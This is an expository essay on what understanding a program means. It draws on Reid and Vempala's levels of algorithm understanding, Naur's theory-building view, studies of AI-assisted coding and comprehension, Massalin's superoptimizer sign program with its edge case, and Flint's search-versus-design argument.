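Reid and Vempala based their five-level scale on Wilkenfeld's 2013 account, so the scale defines understanding by what it allows a person or machine to do. Each level is meant to be harder than the last, although the levels don't formally build on one another.

Level 1, execution, requires giving the right result for every input, such as 24 and 15, that can be handled within a certain limit on time and memory. Level 2, step-by-step evaluation, requires describing the steps the algorithm takes on a given input. For 462 and 948, the first division only swaps the numbers. The next remainders are 24, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6.

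At level 3, one must also be able to write the algorithm down for any two integers, in code or in an unambiguous description.

Level 4 comes in two forms. One is to find an input for which the steps have a given property, or to report that there is none. An example is to find the number below 55 that requires the most steps when one computes its greatest common divisor with 55. The answer is 34, which leads to the remainders 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The other is to explain the algorithm to a particular audience, such as a student who struggles with algebra and remainders. The explanation has to be accurate, shorten the full description by referring to methods the audience knows, and use examples or analogies.

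Level 5 is about changes. One of its two forms is to decide whether another algorithm always gives the same results, or to find inputs on which the steps differ. The example is to decide whether, when x is greater than y, computing the greatest common divisor of 2x and y always takes more divisions than computing that of x and y. It doesn't, since if x is 3 and y is 2, 6 and 2 need only one division, while 3 and 2 need two.

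The other form is to explain such differences in words. Reid and Vempala ask why consecutive Fibonacci numbers require the most rounds. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it. In Euclid's method, m = q × n + r. If m is larger than n, q is at least 1, so m is at least n + r. Each number in the trace is therefore at least the sum of the next two, and the Fibonacci numbers grow as slowly as this allows.

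Taken literally, the definition of level 5 is too strict. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide for every program whether it gives the same results as Euclid's algorithm. A test can therefore cover only reasonable changes, and someone has to decide which changes are reasonable.

### What the students' scores show

Reid and Vempala tested the scale on 34 students in algorithms courses (24 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students). Each student was asked about either Euclid's method or the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the largest flow that a network can carry between two points. The students first rated their own understanding, then answered one question for each level. Reid and Vempala scored each answer out of two points. For explanations, they split the points equally among correctness, suitability for the audience and how well the answer conveyed intuition.

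They left out students who said they did not understand the algorithm or who answered fewer than half of the questions. All eleven of these were undergraduates, which left 10 doctoral students and 13 undergraduates. The overall averages fell steadily from question 1 to question 5, as reported earlier, but the scores for each algorithm are less tidy:

| Question | Euclid, undergraduates | Euclid, doctoral | Flow, undergraduates | Flow, doctoral |
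|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy input | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2. Harder input | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 3. Code | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 4. Finding an example | 0.50 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4. Explaining | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 5. Changes, by mathematics | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| 5. Changes, in words | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The doctoral students who answered questions about Euclid's method scored almost full marks on every question, so their scores don't show the decline the scale predicts. For the flow algorithm, doctoral students found examples more easily than they completed the code, and undergraduates explained the algorithm better than doctoral students did. These averages come from so few students that one or two different answers could have changed the pattern. The students may also have been tired by the last question. Reid and Vempala mention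 fatigue as a possible influence when they compare the students with language models.

The undergraduates all said that they understood Euclid's method, but on average they earned less than half of the points on questions 4 and 5. People's own reports of understanding may therefore be unreliable. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often overestimate how well they understand things, such as how a helicopter gets off the ground. But the students may have been right, if they meant only that they could carry out the method and write the code.

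Reid and Vempala gave the same questions, with varying numbers, to three language models from 2024 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The results are now weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students overall, but below them on question 5. On Euclid's method, it did better at writing the code (2.00) than at working through a harder input (1.57), the reverse of the scale's order. GPT-3.5 offered 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample to a true statement about greatest common divisors, although its own calculation gave 2 on both sides.

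### Could the answers be memorised?

A high score might come from memory. Reid and Vempala reply that the models almost certainly hadn't seen the exact calculations before, because the numbers were random. A high score on random numbers is strong evidence that a person knows a method, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and nobody memorises a table that large. But a computer can easily store one, so the same score is weaker evidence about a machine unless we know something about how it works.

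Even for people, random numbers only help with questions that have many versions. A student who has learned from a textbook that Fibonacci numbers are the worst case for Euclid's method can answer 34 to the question about 55 without knowing why. Reid and Vempala argue that we don't necessarily need to know where a representation came from to judge how useful it is, and that students too have probably met these facts before. This is fair, since someone can understand an explanation they first read in a book. But then the test has to include questions the book doesn't answer.

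One of the flow questions worked better in this respect. The task was to construct a network on which the algorithm sends exactly six separate flows before it stops. An easy solution is to draw six routes side by side. Six of the nine students who received this question did so, and the other three didn't attempt it. None of the GPT models' networks needed six flows.

For Euclid's method, one could ask a student for the smallest pair of numbers that takes five rounds in the nearest-multiple version. A student who remembers only the Fibonacci numbers will probably answer 13 and 8, which take five rounds in the ordinary version but only three in this one. The right answer is 41 and 29, which lead to 12, 5, 2, 1 and 0. A student can find it by working backwards from 0, because in this version each number after the first two is at most half of the one before it.

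## Does understanding include knowing what the program is for and how to change it?

A student could answer every question about Euclid's method in the last section and still have no idea why anyone would want a greatest common divisor. That hardly seems to matter, because mathematics alone explains why each line of the program is there. Most programs are different. This one works out a charge in cents:

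```
def charge(days):
    if days <= 14:
        return 0
    return (days - 14) * 20
```

For 17 days it returns 60. A reader can trace the program, describe its whole mapping and say how each result depends on 14 and 20. But the text gives no reason for those numbers. Suppose the program calculates fines for a library that lends books for two weeks and charges 20 cents for each day after that. Does a reader who doesn't know this fail to understand the program?

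### Naur's theory of a program

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, which he calls their theory of the program, and that the program's text and documentation are secondary. He takes this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must know its general laws and also be able to see how they apply to pendulums and planets.

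According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond what the documentation records:

1. They can relate the program to the world. For each part of the text they can say what it corresponds to, and for each relevant fact about the world they can say where the program deals with it. In `charge`, 14 is the loan period. The borrower's name appears nowhere because the fine doesn't depend on it.
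2. They can justify each part. Without the condition, `charge` would return −80 for a book that came back after ten days, and the library doesn't pay people for returning books early.
3. They can respond well when someone asks for a change, because they see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

Suppose the library starts lending books to students for 21 days. A programmer who doesn't know what 14 stands for might add a line that returns 0 for students up to day 21. On day 22 a student would then owe 160 cents instead of 20, because the program's last line still counts from day 14. Another line could fix this, but the next type of borrower would need two more. A programmer who knows that 14 is the loan period in both places can replace it with a variable, and the program will work for any loan period.

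Once someone has fixed the first version, both give the right fines. Naur argues that many different changes can be correct in this sense, but only some fit the theory of the program. He thinks that only someone who has the theory can tell which ones do, and that a program decays when people without it make the changes.

Naur supports this with two cases, which he knew from his own experience or from people directly involved. In one, a group had written a good compiler, a program that translates code in a programming language into machine instructions. A second group wanted to extend the compiler to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group.

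The second group sent its proposals to the first for review. Several important ones didn't use facilities already in the compiler's structure, and instead added patches that would have destroyed its simplicity and power. The first group spotted these problems immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made it useless.

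The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting during its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites where the system ran had documentation and full guidance on its use, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

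These cases are good evidence that reading is often not enough. But in both, some of the missing knowledge had been written down. The compiler's documentation discussed at length the facilities that the second group ignored, and Naur attributes the difficulties with the monitoring system to an inadequate understanding of the existing documentation.

### Could the theory be written down?

Naur makes the much stronger claim that nobody could write the theory down, even in principle. His argument has three steps:

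1. To change a program well, one must recognise how the new demand is similar to what the program already does.
2. People recognise such similarities as they recognise faces, tunes or the taste of wine, without criteria that anyone could state.
3. So no set of rules can express the theory.

Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may still run and give useful results, and its death becomes visible only when nobody can respond intelligently to a demand for change. New programmers can keep a program alive by working closely with the old ones, but he writes that reviving a dead one from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

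One could object that the first compiler group gave its advice in words, which somebody could have written down. Naur could reply that the group knew what to say only after it had seen the proposals, and that nobody can comment in advance on every possible proposal. However, a short text can settle an unlimited number of cases, as Euclid's method does in finding the greatest common divisor of any two numbers. The argument therefore depends on the claim that no criteria can capture the similarities.

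That claim is less plausible now. Computers can recognise faces, so a procedure for doing so can be written down, although a person couldn't learn to recognise faces by reading it. Texts can also teach people to see similarities without stating criteria for them, as physics textbooks do with worked examples and exercises.

Lomont's work is a counterexample to the claim about revival, since he worked out a theory of the inverse square root program from a few lines of code. Naur soon softens the claim, saying that people should attempt a revival only in exceptional situations because it is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. He would usually prefer to let the new team solve the problem from scratch.

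Lomont's job was easier because the program's task was purely mathematical. Nobody could work out from `charge` alone that it is about library books, though the two-word comment "loan period" would help a lot. A system of 200,000 lines would need a vast number of such comments, and its readers would have to remember the right one at the right moment. Naur compares learning a program's theory to learning a musical instrument, which takes practice under supervision. I think this comparison supports a weaker but plausible claim, that documentation could be complete and still not be enough to teach someone the program, just as a complete piano manual could fail to make anyone a pianist.

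### One program for a chess game and a war

Philosophers of computer science disagree about whether a purpose is part of an algorithm. Robin Hill argues that it is, and that an algorithm has the form "To achieve G, do P", where G is a goal and P a procedure. One of Hill's examples is Rot13, a simple way of disguising text by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that HELLO becomes URYYB. The instruction to move each letter 13 places leaves out both the aim of disguising text and the reason for choosing 13. The alphabet has 26 letters, so following the instruction twice restores the original, and nobody needs a separate method for decoding.

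In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, William Rapaport (2015) mostly raises questions about this view, but he leans towards thinking that "Do P" is enough. He recalls a teaching assistant introducing him to a spreadsheet by telling him to enter a number in one cell, another number in a second, and a formula in a third. He followed the instructions without knowing that he was adding two numbers. When he found out, his reaction was "Why didn't you tell me that before we began?" Rapaport concludes that knowing the goal helps people understand what they are doing, but that they can carry out the procedure without knowing it. So he and Hill agree that the goal matters to understanding, even if it is not part of the algorithm.

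A single procedure can also serve several goals. In 1978 the philosopher Jerry Fodor, following a suggestion by Georges Rey, imagined two computers that go through exactly the same steps, though one simulates the Six-Day War and the other a game of chess. Rapaport asks whether they run one algorithm or two. He also mentions a real case that comes close, a method for analysing X-ray measurements that can solve Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications.

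In an example of Michael Rescorla's, which Rapaport discusses, even the correctness of a result depends on how people read it. A machine runs Euclid's method on the numerals 115 and 20 and prints 5, which is correct for people who write numbers in base 10. In base 13, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the same machine running in the same way would give people who use base 13 a wrong answer.

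The program `charge` could also be used by a warehouse that stores parcels free for two weeks and then charges 20 cents a day. After 1,000 days the program returns 19,720 cents, or nearly 200 dollars. The library would probably want to cap the fine at the price of the book, but the warehouse might want to keep charging because the parcel still takes up space. Whether to add a cap therefore depends on what the program is for, and nobody can decide that by studying its text more closely.

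One could say that someone who knows every step of `charge` but not what it is used for understands the program and is ignorant only of its setting. A programmer who moved from the library to the warehouse would learn nothing new about how the program works. This seems right if "how it works" means how the program computes its results from its inputs.

But people also ask why a program is the way it is, and its specification may not be enough to explain that. The specification and some mathematics justify every line of Euclid's program, so someone who has never heard of fractions or floor tiles is missing nothing about the program itself. The specification of `charge`, "free for 14 days, then 20 cents a day", is enough to show that writing 41 instead of 14 would be a mistake, but not whether the specification is out of date or what the program should do about a book that never comes back.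 The more a program's details depend on facts outside its specification, the less plausible it is that someone who doesn't know those facts is ignorant only of the program's setting.

### What programmers learn from reading code

Experienced programmers can also know a program's steps better than its purpose. Détienne's 1996 conference paper *What model(s) for program understanding?* compares several psychological models of how people read programs. In one, readers recognise familiar patterns and infer the program's goals from them. In another, they build up a network of statements from the text alone. A third treats reading as problem solving, in which programmers decide what to look at next. Programmers do jump around in the code, and in one study 17% of their searching went backwards.

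Détienne prefers a model that Nancy Pennington had applied to programs, in which readers form two representations. The program model contains the individual operations and their order. The domain model contains the program's goals and the things in the world it deals with. For `charge`, the program model includes the fact that the last line runs only if `days` is more than 14, and the domain model includes the fact that a book is overdue after two weeks.

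According to Détienne, Pennington found in 1987 that expert programmers who had read a short program answered questions about the order of its steps more accurately than questions about its goals. This was true even when they knew they would have to modify the program later but not how. After modifying it, they did better on the goals. This fits Naur's emphasis on change, and Pennington took it as evidence that modifying a program makes programmers build a domain model. But the programmers had also spent more time reading the program by then, and Détienne points out that the experiment could not separate the two effects.

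In one study that Détienne cites, experts wrote comments for someone else's program, and nearly twice as many comments described details of the code as described anything more abstract. Asking newcomers to document a program may therefore be a poor way to record what it is for. By contrast, programmers who want to reuse part of an old program in a new design look for the goals and constraints of the original, or try to infer them.

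### People who are responsible for code an AI wrote

People who write a program by hand build up a theory of it as they go, but when an AI writes the code, there may never have been a team that had that theory. Programmers have started to call this problem cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it for their work. In the 76 blog posts, articles and other sources the paper reviews, programmers say this debt builds up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. These are personal accounts, but several experiments have tried to measure the effect.

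Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied software developers who were learning a new library, a collection of ready-made code. According to an account by the AI company Anthropic, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used Python every week. They all wrote two small features with the library, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, this group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group with AI finished the coding about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance.

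Participants who used the AI mainly to write or debug code averaged less than 40%, while those who also asked it for explanations, or asked only conceptual questions, averaged at least 65%. These groups were tiny, and the best one, which averaged 86%, had two members. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. It also cites an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people in which access to an assistant *raised* scores on a later test without AI, mostly among those who asked for explanations.

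The quiz was about the library rather than any particular program. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested people on code they had just produced. The 35 participants were students, academics and developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. They did not know what the next task would be. The experimenter then planted four errors in each of the two programs a participant had written and five in a finished version of the third, and asked the participant to find them.

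| Code | Errors found | Estimated seconds per error | Found errors put down to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 | 59.3% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 | 34.3% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 | |

The participants did much better on code they had produced with the chatbot than on unseen code, so they had learned something from prompting and checking. The difference between the first two rows is smaller, and some of it seems to be memory rather than understanding, judging by the last column. The chatbot also saved about ten minutes of programming, while searching for errors took only half a minute longer. But each program was a single function, and some participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. Ten admitted checking the chatbot's code only superficially.

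Finding a planted error doesn't require knowing what the program is for. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of purpose and change more directly. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an AI agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The students then answered questions about which elements their code contained, what a given piece was for, and how the website would change if that piece were different.

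The agent users built better games but scored much lower on the questions overall, though the study found no clear difference on the questions about changes. Both groups then had to extend their games without the agent, for example by letting a player win by taking all four corners, and they did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues' explanation is that the agent users started with better code but understood it less, and these two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, a successful change is an imperfect test of Naur's third ability, because success also depends on how good the existing code is. The study is also limited because all the participants were students, and because a language model wrote the questions and marked the games, although the researchers checked samples of its work.

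In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of Naur's second compiler group. They asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without AI and then with the assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, the students took half as long on the first part of the task and passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. Their scores for understanding the application were 7.9 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.3 with it. The study is too small to rule out a real difference in either direction. But the students already knew the application by the second round, so one would have expected their scores to rise.

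One student passed nine of the 13 tests with Copilot but got no points for predicting what removing certain pieces of code would do. The student described using "my knowledge of the larger picture" while the AI took care of the smaller tasks. The card operators at Los Alamos had the opposite problem before Feynman's lecture, because they knew what to do at each step but not what the calculation was for. If this student were typical, people who work with AI would still know what a program is for but no longer know why its individual parts are there.

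The evidence is mixed. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices had to find a fault planted in how a working application fetched its data. Participants who had used AI without restrictions mostly searched the visible parts of the page, such as the buttons. They knew what the application should do, but not which part of the code did it. In contrast, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026) surveyed developers, who said they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often when using AI. They also felt less in control of its design, but reported practically no difference in how much they found and fixed bugs.

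AI can also make up for what people don't understand. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people changing unfamiliar code, participants with AI succeeded more often, and the AI sometimes overcame their mistaken ideas of how the system worked. Naur thought a program's death would become visible when nobody could respond intelligently to a demand for change. If an AI can respond, a program could keep changing for years without anyone noticing that no person has its theory.

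## What changes when a program was found by search and checking?

A computer can also produce a program by generating candidates, running each on some test inputs, and keeping one that gives the right results. Nobody needs a theory of that program, in Naur's sense, to find it.

### Four instructions for the sign of a number

Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, describes a tool that looks for the shortest program that does a given job on a particular processor. One such job is to find the sign of a number:

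```
def sign(x):
    if x > 0:
        return 1
    if x < 0:
        return -1
    return 0
```

A compiler turned a version of this program into nine machine instructions. According to Massalin, most programmers who write machine instructions by hand would need eight, including comparisons and jumps, and clever ones can manage with six. The superoptimizer found a program of four instructions without any jumps. It works as follows:

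1. A person supplies a machine-code program that already does the job, and chooses which of the processor's instructions the search may use. The supplied program serves as the specification.
2. The superoptimizer generates every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on.
3. It skips sequences with an obvious waste in them, such as copying the same value to the same place twice. Without the waste they would be shorter, and it has already tried all the shorter programs.
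4. It runs each remaining candidate on a few inputs, and discards it as soon as a result differs from that of the supplied program.
5. It prints the first candidate that passes every test, and stops. A person then inspects that program.

For the sign program, the first three test inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. They quickly eliminated programs that always returned the same answer or returned their input unchanged. Candidates that passed all three tests then had to give the correct answer for every number from −1024 to 1024.

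The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer compared programs by logic instead. It wrote each output as a formula in the input bits, which showed whether two programs agreed on every input. But it could check only about 40 candidates a second, enough for programs of up to three instructions. With test inputs, the speed rose to 50,000 a second, and the superoptimizer found programs of 12 instructions in several hours. It could do this only because people had narrowed the search. In five hours at that speed, it could test 900 million candidates, which would cover all sequences of 12 instructions only if there were at most five choices for each instruction.

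The sign program uses two registers, which are storage places inside the processor. The number starts in d0, and its sign ends up in d1. The program also uses the carry, a bit that becomes 1 when an addition gives a result too large for 32 bits or when a subtraction has to borrow.

```
add.l  d0,d0    d0 becomes d0 + d0
subx.l d1,d1    d1 becomes d1 - d1 - carry
negx.l d0       d0 becomes 0 - d0 - carry
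addx.l d1,d1    d1 becomes d1 + d1 + carry
```

For −5, 0 and 7 the trace is:

| Instruction | −5 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add.l d0,d0` | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 14, carry 0 |
| `subx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx.l d0` | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −14, carry 1 |
| `addx.l d1,d1` | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The processor stores a negative number by adding 2³² to it, so −5 becomes 4,294,967,291. As a result, the first bit is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others. Massalin uses this to explain the program. The first instruction doubles the number, which pushes its first bit into the carry. The second subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, which leaves −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise, whatever d1 held before. The third sets the carry to 1 if the number was not zero. The fourth doubles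 d1 and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 for zero and 0 + 1 for a positive number.

### An input outside the tests

The smallest number that fits in 32 bits is −2³¹, or −2,147,483,648. Its bits are a 1 followed by 31 zeros. Doubling it pushes out the 1 and leaves zero in d0.

Massalin writes that the third instruction will "set the carry flag if and only if d0 was nonzero". Taken literally, this would make the carry 0, since d0 now contains zero. The last instruction would then calculate −1 − 1 + 0, and the program would return −2 instead of −1.

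The program returns −1. The first instruction sets the carry to 1. The second calculates d1 − d1 − 1, which is −1. This requires a borrow, so the carry stays 1. The third calculates 0 − 0 − 1, which also requires a borrow. The carry is therefore still 1 at the last instruction, which calculates −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

Reference works for the processor family confirm each step. The third instruction subtracts both the register and the "extend bit" from zero and sets the carry if it has to borrow, according to the reference page *NEGate with eXtend*. The extend bit is a copy of the carry that these instructions read. Motorola's *CPU32 Reference Manual*, which covers a related processor, shows that the second instruction sets the extend bit to the same value as the carry. A formula in the manual also leads to the same result. When a processor of this kind negates a number, the carry becomes 1 if the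 first bit of either the old or the new value is 1. Here the new value is −1, whose first bit is 1, so the carry becomes 1.

More accurately, the third instruction sets the carry to 1 unless d0 and the incoming carry are both 0. Massalin may have meant the number originally in d0, which would make the remark true, but it still wouldn't explain why −2³¹ comes out right.

This matters if someone changes the program. The processor also has a plain `neg` instruction, which ignores the incoming carry. Massalin's remark is literally true of `neg`, so a reader who relied on the remark could conclude that `neg` would work as well as `negx`. With `neg`, the program gives the right sign for every 32-bit number except −2³¹, for which it returns −2. It is as long as Massalin's program and passes every test that Massalin reports. If the search had been allowed to use `neg` and had found this version first,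 it would have stopped there, and the published explanation would have fitted the incorrect program better than the correct one.

On another processor, the Intel 8086, computing the sign of a number takes only three instructions. Cox (2008) reproduces them in a blog post also titled *Superoptimizer*. The first fills a second register with copies of the number's first bit, which sets that register to −1 or 0. The second negates the number, and the third doubles the second register and adds the carry. The program never doubles the number itself, so here the remark is accurate. According to *NEG*, a reference page for Intel's negate instruction, negation sets the carry to 0 only if the number is 0.

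The manual for a later superoptimizer, *A Hacker's Assistant* (2008), advises users to include special values, such as 0 and the most negative number, among the tests. Those tests would have exposed the version with `neg`. It also warns that a program the search finds may work only for the test values, so users have to check for themselves whether it works for all others.

### Why it was kept and why it works

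Someone who asks why the sign program consists of these four instructions could get two true answers. One is that they were the first candidate on a long list to pass the tests. The other is that doubling moves the sign into the carry, subtracting a register from itself turns the carry into −1 or 0, and so on.

When a person designs a program, these answers overlap. Euclid's program replaces m and n with n and the remainder because this leaves the common divisors unchanged, and whoever wrote it presumably knew that. A search also keeps a candidate because it passes the checks, and the candidate passes because of how it works, but nobody has to know how it works. A search that tries every short program doesn't need luck to find one that works, if one exists, although Cox writes that the superoptimizer "works by sheer dumb luck".

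The first answer can be the same for programs that work differently. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, built a second superoptimizer and used it on an IBM processor. One task was to return 1 if a number is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. The search found six programs of two instructions each:

- One moves the first bit to the last place, which gives 1 for a negative number, and then flips it.
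- Two fill the whole register with copies of the first bit, which gives −1 or 0, and then add 1. They differ only in the instruction that adds.
- One flips the first bit and then moves it to the last place.
- Two flip all the bits and then move the first one to the last place. They flip the bits in different ways.

All six passed the same tests at the same length, so that fact cannot explain how any one of them works.

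But a program's history can explain things that its working does not. An early version of Granlund and Kenner's superoptimizer sometimes produced programs with an instruction that cleared every bit of a register except the first. Nothing later in those programs depended on the first bit, so setting the register to zero would have been simpler. But that version's search did not include setting a register to a fixed value, and this instruction was the closest one it did include. The origin of the constant in the inverse square root code is also a fact about a program's history.

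A program found by search is known to be the shortest only among the programs the search covered. Massalin lists a seven-instruction program that multiplies by 625. Granlund and Kenner point out that six instructions are enough, because one meant for calculating addresses can also multiply by 5. Using it four times multiplies by 625, and copying the number to and from the right kind of register takes two more instructions. Massalin's search had tried many instructions, but evidently had not tried using that one to multiply.

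However, a search can show whether a shorter program exists within the set of instructions it tries, which a designer usually doesn't know. A programmer who writes a sign program in four instructions may wonder whether three would do. Massalin can report that four is the minimum for that processor because every shorter candidate failed. Tests can rule a program out more firmly than they can confirm it, so they give stronger evidence that no shorter candidate works than that the four-instruction program does.

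### What a pass is worth

Massalin found that programs that passed the tests were very rarely wrong, and eventually dropped the logical check. Granlund and Kenner had never seen a wrong program pass, but they still recommend checking each one by hand. When a computer tries billions of candidates, some wrong ones might pass by accident. If the test inputs are random, a short calculation shows how likely that is.

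Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs. It passes one random test with probability 1 − e, and m independent tests with probability (1 − e)^m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So if a search tries N candidates, the probability that at least one candidate wrong on a fraction e or more of inputs passes all m tests is at most N(1 − e)^m.

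To keep this risk below 1%, one needs the following numbers of tests:

| Candidates | Wrong on at least 1% of inputs | Wrong on at least 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 4,603 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 1,838 | 18,459 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 3,217 | 32,315 |

About 460 tests are enough for a single program that someone chose before drawing the tests, but not for a search through 2⁴⁰ candidates. If every candidate were wrong on exactly 1% of inputs, we would expect almost 11 billion of them to pass. Most real candidates are wrong on nearly every input, so far fewer would pass, but the person who runs the search doesn't know this in advance.

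The number of tests needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Each doubling of the candidates adds 69 tests, so a trillion times as many candidates require only seven times as many tests. Granlund and Kenner estimate that their search had between 100 and 1,000 choices for each instruction. At 1,000 choices, there are about 2⁴⁰ programs of four instructions, and a fifth instruction would multiply the work of the search by 1,000 but add only about 690 tests.

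The calculation assumes that test results don't influence which candidates the search tries. If they do, N has to include every program the search could have reached, not only those it tried.

The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal about once in 4.3 billion draws. A program for the greatest common divisor that fails whenever its two inputs are equal would almost certainly pass a million random tests, even though its users might enter equal numbers every day.

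Massalin's tests were not random, so the calculation doesn't apply to them. They would miss the error if someone changed `.l` to `.w` in the first and third instructions of the sign program, which would make those instructions use only the last 16 bits of d0. The results would still be right from −32,768 to 32,767, a range that includes every test Massalin reports. But the program would return −1 for 40,000, and it would be wrong for about half of all 32-bit numbers. A set of ten random numbers would miss the error only about one time in a thousand.

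Random tests are unlikely to find the mistake in the version with `neg`, which is wrong only for −2³¹. The chance of drawing that number in 3,217 tries is about one in 1.3 million. A 99% chance would take almost 20 billion tries, nearly five times the number of possible inputs, so it would be easier to test them all. A person who knows how the program works can find the mistake with one well-chosen test.

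### Flint's argument for design

Nobody needs a superoptimizer's reasons for trusting four instructions to extend to an aircraft. In the 2020 essay *Search versus design*, Alex Flint argues that we should be wary of complex things that people find by search. The argument has four premises:

1. To trust a complex artefact, people need to understand how it works, and for this they need a story about it that is both simple and accurate.
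2. Designers build an artefact and its story together.
3. A search keeps whatever does best on its test, whether or not there is such a story about it.
4. Most possible artefacts have no such story.

It follows that a search will usually produce artefacts that people have no good reason to trust, if the artefacts are complex.

Flint uses "simple" to mean easy to grasp rather than short. A set of linked database tables may take a long time to describe but be easy to grasp, because it resembles things people already know. A ring, one of the basic concepts of abstract algebra, has a short definition, but most people need some training to understand it.

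A story about an artefact is accurate if people can treat the artefact as if it were that simple without being harmed or surprised. The story should also make clear, as far as possible, where it is imprecise. Massalin's remark about the carry is simple, and it is accurate enough for a reader who only wants to use the program, but not for one who wants to replace `negx` with `neg`.

Flint requires a good story about the whole artefact, about each of its parts, about the parts of those parts, and so on. At each level, the work of joining the parts must be small enough for a person to check. A car meets these requirements, since its owner can learn to drive it without thinking about the engine, and a mechanic can understand the engine as a set of smaller parts. Biologists have studied trees for centuries, but a tree still does not meet them.

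According to Flint, designers achieve this by alternating between two activities. In construction, they put materials together and find out how they behave. In factorisation, they rearrange what they have built into pieces that each have a short description, as when a programmer moves twenty lines into a function and notes what it returns. On this view, search involves construction but not factorisation.

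### Trust without a story

The first premise is too broad, because people can trust some programs on other grounds. Anyone who doubts the sign program can run it on every 32-bit number and then rely on it without an explanation of the carry. *Search versus design* accepts tests alone for simple artefacts. But whether testing is enough depends more on the number of possible inputs than on how simple the program is. A long, tangled program with one 32-bit input can be easier to test completely than Euclid's short algorithm.

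Proof is another reason to trust a program. Flint imagines training a neural network to sort lists of whole numbers for a use where one mistake would kill people. However many lists it sorts correctly, someone could later give it a longer list than any tested. Flint would therefore take the network apart, write down what each piece does, and then decide whether the whole network sorts correctly, perhaps using formal verification.

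If a proof checker accepted a proof that the network's output is always in order and contains the same numbers as the input, that alone would show that the network sorts correctly. People would still have to trust the checker and the machine, but they wouldn't need to understand the network. Taking the network apart might be the only practical way to find the proof, though, and then an explanation of how it works would help the person or program looking for the proof.

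Sorting is a favourable case because its specification takes one sentence. Nobody has a comparable specification for recognising a dog in a photograph, so there is nothing precise to prove. The premise is much more plausible for such tasks, where people can neither try every input nor state exactly what the right result is.

### Designers without a story

People also write programs that have no good story. Flint describes how this happens when programmers keep adding code without reorganising it, and compares the result to a house where people keep adding electrical cables and never remove the old ones. Programmers who have to work on such code give up on understanding it and use trial and error. Designers can also go wrong by settling on the pieces before they have built enough to know what the problem requires.

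Flint replies that even a badly designed car is far easier to understand than a tree. That may be true of cars, but the programmers of Quake III shipped a function whose central line they apparently could not explain. A program is easier to understand if someone has worked out an explanation of it and passed it on, but a human author may not have done so.

Even a careful designer's story can be wrong. As an informal experiment, Flint spent about five hours writing a small program for managing projects on Google's cloud service, taking notes every ten minutes. When the service returned the error "403 Forbidden", Flint assumed the error had its usual meaning and spent some time changing how the program proved its identity. The real reason was that the project did not exist yet, which Flint discovered by trying the names of existing and nonexistent projects.

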